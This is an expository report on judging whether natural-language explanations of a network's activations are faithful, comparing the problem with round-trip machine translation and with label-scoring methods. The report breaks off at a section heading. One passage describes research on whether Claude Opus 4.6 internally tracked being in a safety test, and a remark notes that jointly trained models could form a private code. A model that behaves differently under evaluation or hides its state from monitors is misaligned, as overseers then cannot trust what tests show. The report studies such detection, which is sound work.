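# Judging whether a learned explanation faithfully translates a network's internal representations

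## What does it mean to translate a network's internal state into words?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. One branch of it produces short English texts that state what some part of the network's internal state represents. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, extended such texts to several short paragraphs about a single state. They trained a copy of a language model to write about the original's internal state and called the resulting texts translations (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Anthropic used them in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The training did not directly reward the texts for being true, and some of their statements were plainly false.

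A machine translation can be fluent but wrong, so evaluators have long scored fluency and accuracy separately. Doing the same helps when evaluating explanations of a network, although the analogy fails in some important ways.

### From text to numbers

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the output of the layer below. An *activation* is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one token. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes the activation at layer *l* as a(*l*) = f(*l*)(a(*l*−1)), where f(*l*) is that layer's computation and a(0) is the input. The *target model* is the network whose activations need explaining. In a large model, each activation contains thousands of unlabelled numbers.

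Suppose a target model processes this passage: "The greyhound left the trap late, but by the second bend it had caught the field." To keep the arithmetic small, suppose also that its activation at the last token has only four entries, (2, 1, 3, 0). Researchers try to break such a list into *features*. A feature is either a neuron, which here means a single entry, or a direction, which is a fixed pattern across several entries, treated as one unit of meaning. Let the direction (1, 0, 1, 0) stand for dogs and (0, 1, 1, 0) for racing. Then

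2 × (1, 0, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 3, 0),

and the activation turns out to hold a strong "dogs" component and a weaker "racing" one.

Both directions contribute to the third entry, so someone watching only that entry would see it rise for both poodles and Formula 1 and could not give it one name. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), reports that real neurons often behave this way. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have entries, so the directions have to overlap.

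A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to find a large dictionary of these directions and to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. In the example, the dictionary might hold ten directions, eight of which have zero weight for this token. The sum only approximates the activation, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) notes. If the activation had been (2.1, 0.9, 3, 0.1), the same two directions with the same weights would have left an error of (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1).

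Researchers have not settled which unit is the right one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that one common type of neuron gives as sparse a breakdown as a sparse autoencoder, so single neurons remain serious candidates. Joshi and colleagues define a feature purely geometrically and require further evidence to determine whether a given feature means anything. That caution seems right, because training rewards a sparse autoencoder for rebuilding activations from few directions, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reward would be just as high if no one could understand any of those directions.

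### Labels and descriptions

The names "dogs" and "racing" in the example are *labels*. A label is a short text about one feature, and it covers many inputs. A person or a language model writes one by looking at the passages on which the feature is most active and noting what they have in common. Researchers at OpenAI first automated this in 2023, for the neurons of the early language model GPT-2. Because a label generalises from these passages, it can be wrong about other inputs. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes such a failure, in which a feature labelled "coffee" also responds to an unrelated word that shares four letters with it. The OpenAI researchers warned of a less visible failure. A label can predict a feature's activity very well because it names something that usually accompanies the real cause, and then stop predicting it when the data change.

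A *description* is a text about the activation at one layer, for one token of one input. It should cover whatever that activation holds, which for the greyhound passage might include the dog, the race, the late start and the fact that a sentence has just ended. The texts from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are descriptions of four or five short snippets each. They come from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one writes the description and the other tries to rebuild the activation from it.

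A description can state how concepts are related, which a list of labels cannot. The labels "dogs, racing" could mean that a dog is racing or that a racing driver owns a dog. Stating the relation is much of a description's appeal, but it also creates more ways to be wrong. A description is also harder to test. Someone who doubts the label "dogs" can run a thousand new passages through the network and see when the feature responds, whereas a description covers a single event and implies nothing about the next passage.

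### Adequacy and fluency

One description of the activation from the greyhound passage is "Dog race thing. One fast dog, was behind, now level with other dogs. Race not finish." Another is "A warm and practical guide to adopting a retired greyhound, with advice on diet, exercise and introducing the dog to young children." If the activation holds what the passage contains, the clumsy description is true and the polished one is false, although it gets the breed right. A reader who hadn't seen the passage would probably trust the polished one.

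In machine translation, *adequacy* is how well a translation conveys the meaning of its source, and *fluency* is its grammatical correctness and naturalness, as Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) define them in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* They trace discussion of the two back to 1966. The Linguistic Data Consortium later drew up a five-point scale for each, for the evaluation workshops of the US standards institute NIST (*Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods*, 2016). Raters struggled to tell a translation that kept "most" of the meaning from one that kept "much" of it, according to *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), and organisers switched to asking which of several translations was better. More tellingly, monolingual raters could judge fluency, but judging adequacy required people who knew both languages.

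This is because judging fluency and judging adequacy require different evidence. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) explain in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that fluency is a property of the output, so an evaluator can judge it almost entirely from the output. Adequacy is a relation between output and source, and a translation that drops a clause, swaps a name or reverses who did what to whom may show no sign of the error. They add that a translator can also go wrong by being too definite. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the English does not settle whose proposal it was, so a translation that picks one man has added something. The greyhound passage has a similar gap. The dog caught the field, but nobody has won yet, so a description that reports a victory is inadequate, however natural the inference.

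In practice, too, fluency is a poor measure of adequacy. Shayegh and colleagues took translations from 2023 and 2024 in which experts had marked every error, split the errors into fluency errors and adequacy errors, and compared the systems in pairs. In 26% to 33% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, ranking the two systems by fluency gave a different result from ranking them by adequacy.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw a parallel distinction in interpretability between *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of how the program reached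 it. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. In another of their thought experiments, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what drove the answer.

Faithfulness corresponds closely to adequacy. Plausibility corresponds less closely to fluency, because a text can persuade by its content as well as its style. The adoption guide stops being plausible once the reader has seen the greyhound passage. But "The model is weighing whether the greyhound will win" fits the passage whether or not the model is doing that. Reading the passage therefore helps a reader rule out only some of the plausible but wrong explanations of a network.

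Authors also differ over what an explanation has to be faithful to. For Jacovi and Goldberg, it is the reasoning behind a decision. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, judges each claim in a description by whether it is true of the activation, and explicitly excludes whether the description captures the computation that follows. A description could meet Dingeto's standard but not Jacovi and Goldberg's. This report uses a broad sense, in which an explanation is faithful if it is true of the network's state or processing, whichever it describes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and someone can always find an input on which it fails. Measuring the degree is still an open problem. Researchers rely on indirect tests with different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with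 Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that the results can vary between tasks and models.

### Where the comparison with translation breaks down

The adequacy scale required a rater who could understand the source, but no one can understand a list of several thousand activations. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

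There is no reference translation either. Machine translation systems usually get their scores by comparison with a version that a human translator wrote. References are expensive and sometimes flawed, but somebody can produce one. Anthropic concedes that it cannot directly check a description, because it does not know what an activation encodes. The closest thing to references in the work of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are the texts they used to start off training, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote those from the passages alone, guessing at what a model reading them would have in mind. (Quality estimation, the branch of translation research that scores an output without any reference, is for this reason the more natural model to borrow from.)

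One state can also have many true descriptions, and unlike good translations of a sentence, they need not carry roughly the same content. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, treats truth as a many-to-many relation between activations and descriptions, and notes that whatever follows from a true description is also true. If "a greyhound is racing" is true of an activation, so is "an animal is moving", and so is "the model is processing text", which is true of every activation and therefore useless. Because truth alone is too weak a requirement, Denamganaï measures how informative a description is as −log μ, where μ is the share of activations it is true of. With base-2 logarithms, a description true of every activation scores 0 bits, one true of 1 in 64 activations scores 6, and one true of 1 in 4,096 scores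 12. A good description is true and scores high, but each detail added to raise the score gives the writer another chance to be wrong.

Philosophers studied a version of this problem before language models existed. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language from its speakers' behaviour alone, and Donald Davidson extended the question to the speakers' beliefs. Joshi and colleagues draw on both to make the point that the same behaviour can be interpreted in several ways. A word that seems to mean "cold" might refer to temperature, to discomfort or to a metaphor, and the linguist can rule out only the interpretations that their experiments can test. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the project to AI, where the interpreter starts from the system's algorithm and computational states and has to work out its beliefs and desires.

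Quine's linguist could assume that the speakers had human senses and needs, but a network may use concepts for which English has no word. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, a method its investigators understood only afterwards, and image classifiers that recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Someone labelling a feature in such a classifier might well write "fish". The label would read well and predict the feature's activity on most photographs, but it would be wrong. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for machine concepts. Until then, a description in ordinary English can only approximate such a concept, and readers will not be able to tell from the wording that it is an approximation.

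### What an explanation can be about

How far anyone can check an explanation depends on what it is about. Denamganaï separates truths about the input, truths determined by the internal state, and truths about the model's processing, including its plans and intentions. One sentence can contain all three: "The passage describes a dog race, the late start is still represented, and the model is about to name the winner."

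The claim that the passage describes a dog race is about the text, so anyone with the passage can check it without access to the network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caught many errors this way. In one case, the passage was about Korean historical records, and the description referred to a specific chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not name.

The passage alone cannot show whether the activation still represents the late start, because a network does not carry every detail of its input forward to every layer and token. Researchers usually check with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read one property from activations. Using probes on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, Dingeto recovered specific facts from a text only about a third as accurately as its general subject (roughly 6% against 18%, after correction for chance). This kind of check requires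 access to the network and examples where the answer is known, so an outsider with only the transcript cannot do it. Joshi and colleagues stress that even a successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations, not whether the network uses it.

"The model is about to name the winner" is a claim about the model's processing. If the next words name a winner, that only weakly supports the claim, because a model could produce them without having prepared anything. Experiments on the model give better evidence. Denamganaï tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question by running the model again without the hint. Few claims about processing can be tested so directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 privately believed a conversation was a safety test. They acknowledge that nobody can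 observe such a belief, so they checked whether descriptions of the model's internal state mentioned testing more often when they should. Mentions were more frequent on evaluations than in ordinary use, rose and fell when the researchers pushed the internal state towards or away from the idea of being tested, and tended to become rarer when the prompts were made more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. They object that the experiments do not show that this state is a belief about being tested, because a state that registered only that a prompt looks artificial, or is formatted like a benchmark, would have changed in the same way.

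## What does translating there and back reveal about a translation?

A *round trip* translates a text into another language (the forward translation) and back again (the back-translation), then compares the result with the original. People use round trips because they can make the comparison in a language they read. For example, an English speaker who doesn't read Korean can have a letter translated into Korean and back, then judge whether it still means the same thing. Natural language autoencoders apply the same idea to activations, the numbers inside a network, which nobody can read either.

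Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, trace the use of this method for checking translations to a 1970 paper by Richard Brislin on cross-cultural research. Free online translation brought it to many more people in the 1990s, and physicians now use it with instructions for patients. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, describes a farm machinery maker that publishes each manual in 16 to 26 languages. Such a company rarely has a reviewer for every language, but with back-translation, one engineer who reads English could check them all.

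Specialists in machine translation mostly thought the method worthless, though hardly anyone had tested it before Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*.

### Somers's experiments

Somers ran four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free online systems. Two were French tourist-office pages and two came from the proceedings of the European Parliament. Each system translated each text and then translated its own output back, which gave 20 pairs of translations. Somers scored these with two standard measures. BLEU counts the words and short word sequences that an output shares with a reference text. The F-score combines the share of output words that appear in the reference with the share of reference words that appear in the output. The reference was a human translation for the forward leg and the original text for the return.

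If round trips were informative, a system with a good forward score would tend to have a good return score. The correlation between the two was essentially zero (−0.04) with BLEU. With the F-score it was 0.61, meaning one score accounted for about 37% of the variation in the other, which Somers called "nowhere near useful" for choosing a system. For two of the four texts, the system with the best forward translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip. Some systems had nearly equal forward scores, which would weaken any correlation, but that doesn't explain why the return scores were often higher than the forward ones, especially where the forward translation was worst.

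Somers attributed this to the systems of the time falling back on word-for-word substitution when they couldn't analyse a sentence. Substituting the words a second time brought back much of the original vocabulary. One sentence from the European Parliament, about people being pleased at an acquittal, was translated into mangled German and came back beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us". It still contained about two thirds of the original's words and scored 0.59 on BLEU.

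A second experiment tested whether users could at least tell from a round trip that a particular text would translate badly. Somers compared three of the original texts with three easy ones: the story of Goldilocks, some Canadian weather bulletins and entries from a tourist's phrase book. One system of middling quality translated all six. Its forward translations scored clearly higher on the easy texts, but its round-trip BLEU scores were about the same for all six. The correlation between forward and round-trip scores was −0.31 with BLEU and 0.59 with the F-score, though six texts are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

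Somers concluded that round-trip translation was good for "absolutely nothing", but cautioned that the results might reflect flaws in the scoring as much as in the method. Both measures reward shared vocabulary whether or not the sentence makes sense, so Somers wanted the experiments repeated with human raters.

### How a round trip misleads

Even with better scoring, a round trip can pass a bad translation or fail a good one. It translates a text *x* with a forward translator *f*, translates the result back with a return translator *b*, and compares *x* with *b*(*f*(*x*)). This doesn't directly test whether *f*(*x*) means the same as *x*, which is what the user wants to know.

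A good translation can produce a bad back-translation. Somers had a system translate "Select this link to look at our home page" into Italian, and the Italian was quite acceptable. When the system translated it back, the English read "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." Someone who read only English would have blamed the Italian. The back-translation alone cannot show which of the two steps introduced an error. Even two good human translators would not be expected to reproduce the original word for word.

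A bad translation can also come back perfect, because errors on the two legs cancel. Somers's example is "tit for tat", which one system turned into "melharuco para o tat", a meaningless phrase in which the first noun is a bird and the last is still English. The same system then turned this back into "tit for tat". In the extreme case, *f* replaces every word with the next one in the dictionary and *b* replaces it with the previous one. Every text then survives perfectly, although nobody could understand the version in the middle. (Two models trained together could arrive at a private code of this sort.)

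An error can vanish even when the return translator makes no mistake. Suppose the sentence about Ravi, Mohan and "his proposal" is translated into a language that requires the translator to say whose proposal it was, and the translator picks Ravi. A competent return translator may well write "his" again. The English then matches the original exactly, even though the translation specifies whose proposal it was and the original does not.

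Crone, Power and Weldon (2020), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, found that an English-to-German system had copied some sentences unchanged instead of translating them. These were mainly sentences full of names and titles. The system translating back into English left them unchanged too, so the two English texts matched exactly and the failed translations got the highest possible score.

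The most troublesome failure occurs when the system translating back is good at guessing what the original must have said. Oksanen measured this with two farm-machinery manuals that together covered 24 languages. Oksanen planted errors in the translations that could injure someone: a changed number or unit, a word replaced by its opposite, a missing "not", or "must" weakened to "should". Two versions of a small open model, EuroLLM-1.7B, then translated the altered sentences back into English. One was the released version, and the other had been trained further on ten other manuals from the same manufacturer. Both were instructed not to correct anything.

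The original version left 87% of these errors visible in the English, and the specially trained one left 67%. The difference was largest for weakened obligations, where the original version preserved 94% of the errors and the trained one 30%, mostly because it restored "must". For example, the trained version translated an Estonian sentence saying that used oil *should* be collected into an English one saying that it *must* be. Oksanen compared the texts by eye for nine such items from each version and could see the planted error in all nine from the original version and in none from the trained one.

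Meanwhile, the trained model looked like the better translator, because its score on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, rose from 80.0 to 84.9 on the unaltered manuals. Part of the reason was memory, since the test manuals repeated many sentences from the training manuals. But the share of weakened obligations left visible also fell in new text, from 94% to 42%. Oksanen attributes this to the training pairs. In 40% of the pairs whose English contained an obligation such as "must", a faithful back-translation would have lacked it, often because the other language preferred a plain imperative. The model could learn from these pairs to write "must" even when the source has no equivalent. The experiment covers one small model and one company's manuals, so the percentages may not carry over. But training any return translator to reproduce originals could cause the same problem, because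 it rewards guessing the original wording as much as translating faithfully.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

*The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation* (Aiken and Park, 2010) tested round-trip translation with human ratings. Aiken and Park used Google Translate to translate ten English passages, ranging from a children's story to a dense paragraph on economic development, into Korean and back. A native English speaker then rated the results for comprehensibility from 0 to 100. These ratings correlated at 0.65 with ratings of a one-way translation, and Aiken and Park concluded that round-trip quality predicts one-way quality. BLEU scores did not correlate significantly with the ratings, which supports Somers's (2005) doubts about BLEU.

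This result is weaker than it looks because the one-way translations ran from Korean to English, starting from text written by a fluent Korean speaker. They therefore tested the return leg, which every round trip also contains, rather than the English-to-Korean leg that an English-speaking user would worry about. There was only one rater, and the two scores for a passage could differ widely. A story about a small witch, for example, scored 75 one way and 45 on the round trip. Aiken and Park also compared rankings of 32 languages by round-trip and one-way scores from earlier studies, but the correlations were not statistically significant.

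Later researchers replaced word counts with *sentence encoders*, models that turn sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that have similar meanings. Crone and colleagues applied them to 7,000 English sentences whose German translations people had already scored. They translated the German back into English with Google Translate, encoded both English texts and measured their similarity by the angle between the two lists. With their first encoder, the similarity correlated with the human scores at 0.07, against 0.05 for BLEU. Other encoders did better, but the method still did worse than the best existing systems.

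The human scores are part of the problem. Raters gave an average of 87 out of 100 to a German sentence that amounted to "Wakan Tanka is a Wakan Tanka Wakan Tanka", where the original concerned religious beliefs before 1890. But encoders also miss differences in meaning. Cao, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *SemMT* that one well-known encoder rated two sentences 93% similar when one contained "at least" and the other "at most". Oksanen had a similar problem using a language model as the judge. It usually treated "must" and "should" as equivalent, so it missed most of the repairs. An error that survives both legs can therefore still go undetected if the comparison is unreliable.

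Results for whole systems were much better. Jihyung Moon and two colleagues published a very similar method in 2020. Crone and colleagues report that it reached a correlation of 0.95 with human scores on a standard English–German test. Oksanen writes that the same work found a strong correlation for whole systems but a weak one for single sentences.

### Round trips with large language models

In 2026, Skorobogat and colleagues revived the method to test chatbots in many languages. Their benchmark, Lost in Translation, uses 200 English texts, including academic abstracts, slang and passages whose meaning depends on tact or implication. A model translates each text through a chain of four languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and then back into English. Eight such chains produce 1,600 samples. Another language model compares the two English texts and deducts 1 point for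 a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text needs a score of at least 80 to pass.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed 97% of the texts on chains of widely used languages and 59% on the two hardest groups of chains, which run through languages such as Hausa, Amharic, Quechua and Guarani. No other model passed more than 32% on those two groups.

Skorobogat and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote between different models' answers, as evidence that round trips measure something useful. Two popular multilingual benchmarks, one of translated mathematics problems and one of regional knowledge, had correlations of −0.09 and −0.26 with the same ratings. The 0.94 is based on six entries: three open models, each with and without extended reasoning. If there are no ties, this means the two rankings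 differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair. Six of the 720 possible orderings agree at least that well, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the entries are not independent because they come in pairs from the same family. The correlation also comes from simpler round trips through one language at a time, in seven major languages, rather than from the four-language chains. LMArena votes also express preferences between answers, which depend on much besides translation accuracy.

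Skorobogat and colleagues argue that modern models largely overcome the classical objections. They wrote 60 more sentences containing idioms, ambiguous words and misleading grammar, ran them through the same chains, and found that models ranked in nearly the same order as before. This is weak support because both rankings come from round trips, so models that were unusually good at repairing their own errors would do well on both. More relevantly, they inspected the translations in between and found that stronger models often kept an awkward phrase awkward on the way back instead of fixing it. That fits Oksanen's results for the model before its special training, which also left most errors visible, but not the results afterwards, when the same instruction to correct nothing had much less effect.

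Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, are more cautious about much the same method. Their benchmark translates 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back, using one language at a time so that a poor score can be traced to a single language. The model under test translates in both directions, in separate requests, and three smaller models rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. For most sentences, the raters also receive a written statement of what must survive. The benchmark excludes puns and deliberate ambiguities, which a round trip would almost always destroy.

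Burkert and colleagues checked the automatic raters against three professional linguists on 300 round trips and found a correlation of 0.78 between the two panels' average scores. Neither panel saw the text in the other language, so the check validates the comparison of two English sentences but does not test the translation between them. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass by luck or through errors that cancel, and that a failure does not show which of the two translations caused it or whether the model misunderstood the text or expressed it badly.

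Their averages nonetheless look sensible, rising with the amount of training text available in each language. The correlation between a language's average score and the logarithm of its share of a large web archive is 0.86. On a scale from 0 to 1, German averages 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Their most reliable way of making sentences harder was to include two people of the same sex and leave the reader to infer who did what. Models tended to keep the events but omit who was responsible, so "she dismissed his concerns" would return as a statement that the concerns were dismissed.

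### People who rely on back-translation

Oksanen reviews several studies of users who could not read the target language. In one by Vilém Zouhar and colleagues (2021), back-translation made 52 users more confident in their translations without improving the translations. But in a study of physicians by Mehandru and colleagues (2023), back-translation exposed critical errors in the instructions for a high-risk medicine more often than a quality-estimation score did. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked English speakers to decide whether Spanish translations were fit to share, and back-translation improved their decisions more than three other kinds of feedback did. People also trusted bad translations less often with back-translation (7.2%) than with a language model's written explanations (13.3%).

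These findings are compatible if back-translation helps people reject a bad translation more than it helps them write a good one. If a dose comes back wrong, that is reason to find someone who reads the language, even though the error may have come from the back-translation. For the reasons above, people should be less reassured than they are when the dose comes back right. All these studies used general-purpose translators. With a trained return system like Oksanen's, users would see fewer of the errors they were looking for, and the English would read more like the original.

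### Averages and single translations

Round-trip scores are more reliable for comparing systems than for judging single sentences, partly because averaging reduces random error. Suppose that one system is truly 2 points better than another on a 100-point scale, and that each sentence's round-trip score is off from its true quality by about 20 points in a random direction. On a single sentence, the error is ten times the difference between the systems. Averaged over 2,500 sentences, the error shrinks to about 20/√2,500, or 0.4 points, so the better system will nearly always score higher.

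However, averaging removes only random errors. Word-for-word substitution raised the scores of Somers's systems precisely where they translated worst, and testing more sentences would not have removed that bias. A model that repairs its own mistakes when translating back also raises its score, and both of the 2026 benchmarks have the model under test do the back-translation. Their scores therefore measure how well a model's forward and back translations work together. To compare forward translation alone, it would be better to use the same back-translation system for every model, and to test that system first by planting a few known errors and counting how many remain in its output.

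With those precautions, a hospital could reasonably use round-trip translation to choose between two translation systems for its discharge letters, but a back-translation that matches one original letter would be a poor reason to give that letter's translation to a patient.

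## How is the label of a single feature tested?

To test a label, someone uses it to predict where the feature will be active in new text, then compares the prediction with where the feature is actually active. Researchers now use language models for most of this work, because a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features.

### Predicting activity from a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the original automated test, *simulation scoring*, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Their target model was GPT-2 XL. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability*, the OpenAI team ran 50,000 texts through it and kept the 20 that activated a given neuron most. They gave GPT-4 these texts, along with the neuron's activity on each token, and had it write a short label. Another instance of GPT-4, the *simulator*, then used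 the label to predict the neuron's activity on every token in a set of scoring texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activity.

Suppose a feature responds to breeds of racing dog, and treat each word of "Our old greyhound outran whippets" as one token. The feature's true activity is (0, 0, 8, 0, 2). Its label is "greyhounds", so the simulator predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). Both lists average 2, and subtracting the average leaves (−2, −2, 6, −2, 0) and (−2, −2, 8, −2, −2). To get the correlation, multiply the paired entries, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

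(4 + 4 + 48 + 4 + 0) / √(48 × 80) = 60 / 62.0 ≈ 0.97.

The label misses the whippets completely, but the score is nearly perfect because the large value on "greyhound" dominates the sum. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so a simulator that predicted (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) would get the same 0.97, although its value for "greyhound" is eight times too small.

Simulation scoring is a round trip in which GPT-4 translates a neuron's activity into an English label, the simulator translates the label back into numbers, and those numbers are compared with the neuron's real activity. As with round-trip machine translation, a low score may come from either step, here a bad label or a poor simulator. But a system translating back into English sees only the translation, whereas the simulator sees both the label and the scoring text. Hints in that text about where the activity lies can raise the score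 without any help from the label.

OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, though more than 1,000 reached 0.8. Bills and colleagues also proposed a more demanding test, which replaces the neuron's activity with the simulated values while GPT-2 XL is running and measures how much the model's output changes. The score is 1 − D(simulated)/D(average), where D(simulated) is the change in output caused by the simulated values and D(average) is the change caused by fixing the neuron at its average. A label scores 1 if its simulated values leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they change it as much as the average does. This test took a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation.

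Neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample of texts would often contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on a mix of the texts that activated the neuron most and texts chosen at random. This *top-and-random* sampling became standard, and it causes several of the problems described below.

### Too broad or too narrow

A label can fail by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. Researchers usually measure these errors with precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of places covered by the label where the feature is active, and *recall* is the share of the feature's activations that the label covers.

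Suppose a collection of text contains "don't stop" 60 times, "won't stop" 40 times and "stop" in other contexts 300 times. The feature is then active in 100 places.

| Label | Places covered | Feature active there | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

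Whether a label is too narrow or too broad depends partly on the examples its writer saw. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that labels written from a feature's strongest examples tend to be concise and too narrow, while labels written from its whole range of activity tend to be too broad. A test that uses only the strongest examples would not reveal that a label was too narrow, because the label fits those examples best.

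### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues also introduced tests that take less compute and check only whether a feature is active. They argue that this loses little information, since a feature in a sparse autoencoder is inactive on nearly all text and most of its variation is between inactive and active.

In *detection*, a language model acts as the judge. It reads the label and several whole texts, then picks out the texts that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some words in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the words that activate the feature. A correct item for the racing-dog feature would mark "greyhound" and "whippets", and an incorrect one might mark "our" and "outran".

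Detection is a weak test of whether a label identifies the right words. The label "passages about dog racing" would do well even if the feature is active only on the names of breeds, because the judge doesn't have to identify which word activates it. That label would score lower on fuzzing, since it gives little reason to prefer "greyhound" to "outran". However, a label that names the right word but omits its context, such as "stop" without mentioning "don't" or "won't", can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. With Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, as the judge, they estimated that scoring 100,000 features would cost $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing and $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation. On 81 labels that people had also rated, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59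 for detection.

In practice, both tests are better at detecting labels that are too narrow than labels that are too broad. A narrow label loses points on every active text it fails to cover, but a broad one loses points only if the inactive texts include something it wrongly covers, and a random text is unlikely to contain the word "stop". EleutherAI suggested taking inactive texts from similar features to give the judge near misses, but its first attempt did not fully account for similar features being active together.

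*Generation* tests have the opposite bias. A model writes new texts to fit the label, and the researchers check whether the texts activate the feature. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that broad labels do badly here, because the model writes texts outside the feature's range, while slightly narrow labels do well. The label "*stop* after *don't*" would pass easily, because none of the texts would test *stop* after "won't". Using both generation and detection tests would cover both kinds of error.

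### Errors in high-scoring labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 of OpenAI's labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8. To find labels that were too broad, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. To find labels that were too narrow, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron was active and used GPT-3.5 to check whether the label covered them.

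These labels were among the best-scoring 0.6% of OpenAI's labels, yet on average they were wrong about a third of what they covered (precision 0.64) and missed half of the activity that the search found (recall 0.50). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among the 300 labels, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. All the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which would weaken any correlation, but within that range a label scoring 0.95 was no more reliable than one scoring 0.8.

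Huang and colleagues explain how such labels can score well. Imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the label "the years 2000 and 2001". If the test includes "2000" and "2001" equally often, the label's precision is 0.5. But the simulation score used only ten texts, the five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. The label loses points only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share *p* of all texts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or roughly 5*p* when *p* is small. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the error would go unnoticed 99.5% of the time.

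Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affected the model's output in the way their labels implied. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If certain neurons represent the year, then copying their activity from that prompt into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, times and places, and copied the activity of groups of neurons that GPT-4 had labelled with the relevant concept. On most tasks, this worked about as well as copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons. It worked somewhat better for labels about numbers.

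The network did contain the information, but the labels had not identified the right neurons. When Huang and colleagues instead chose neurons by how closely their measured activity followed the concept, the copying worked far better, and in the first layer the top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. Even so, no single neuron changed the model's behaviour in any task they tried, so part of the problem may be using neurons as the unit of explanation.

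Some labels were also too vague to be clearly right or wrong. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the words "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Precision and recall depend on the answer, so a judge has to interpret the label before testing it, and another judge might interpret it differently.

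### Which scores fall when a label is wrong

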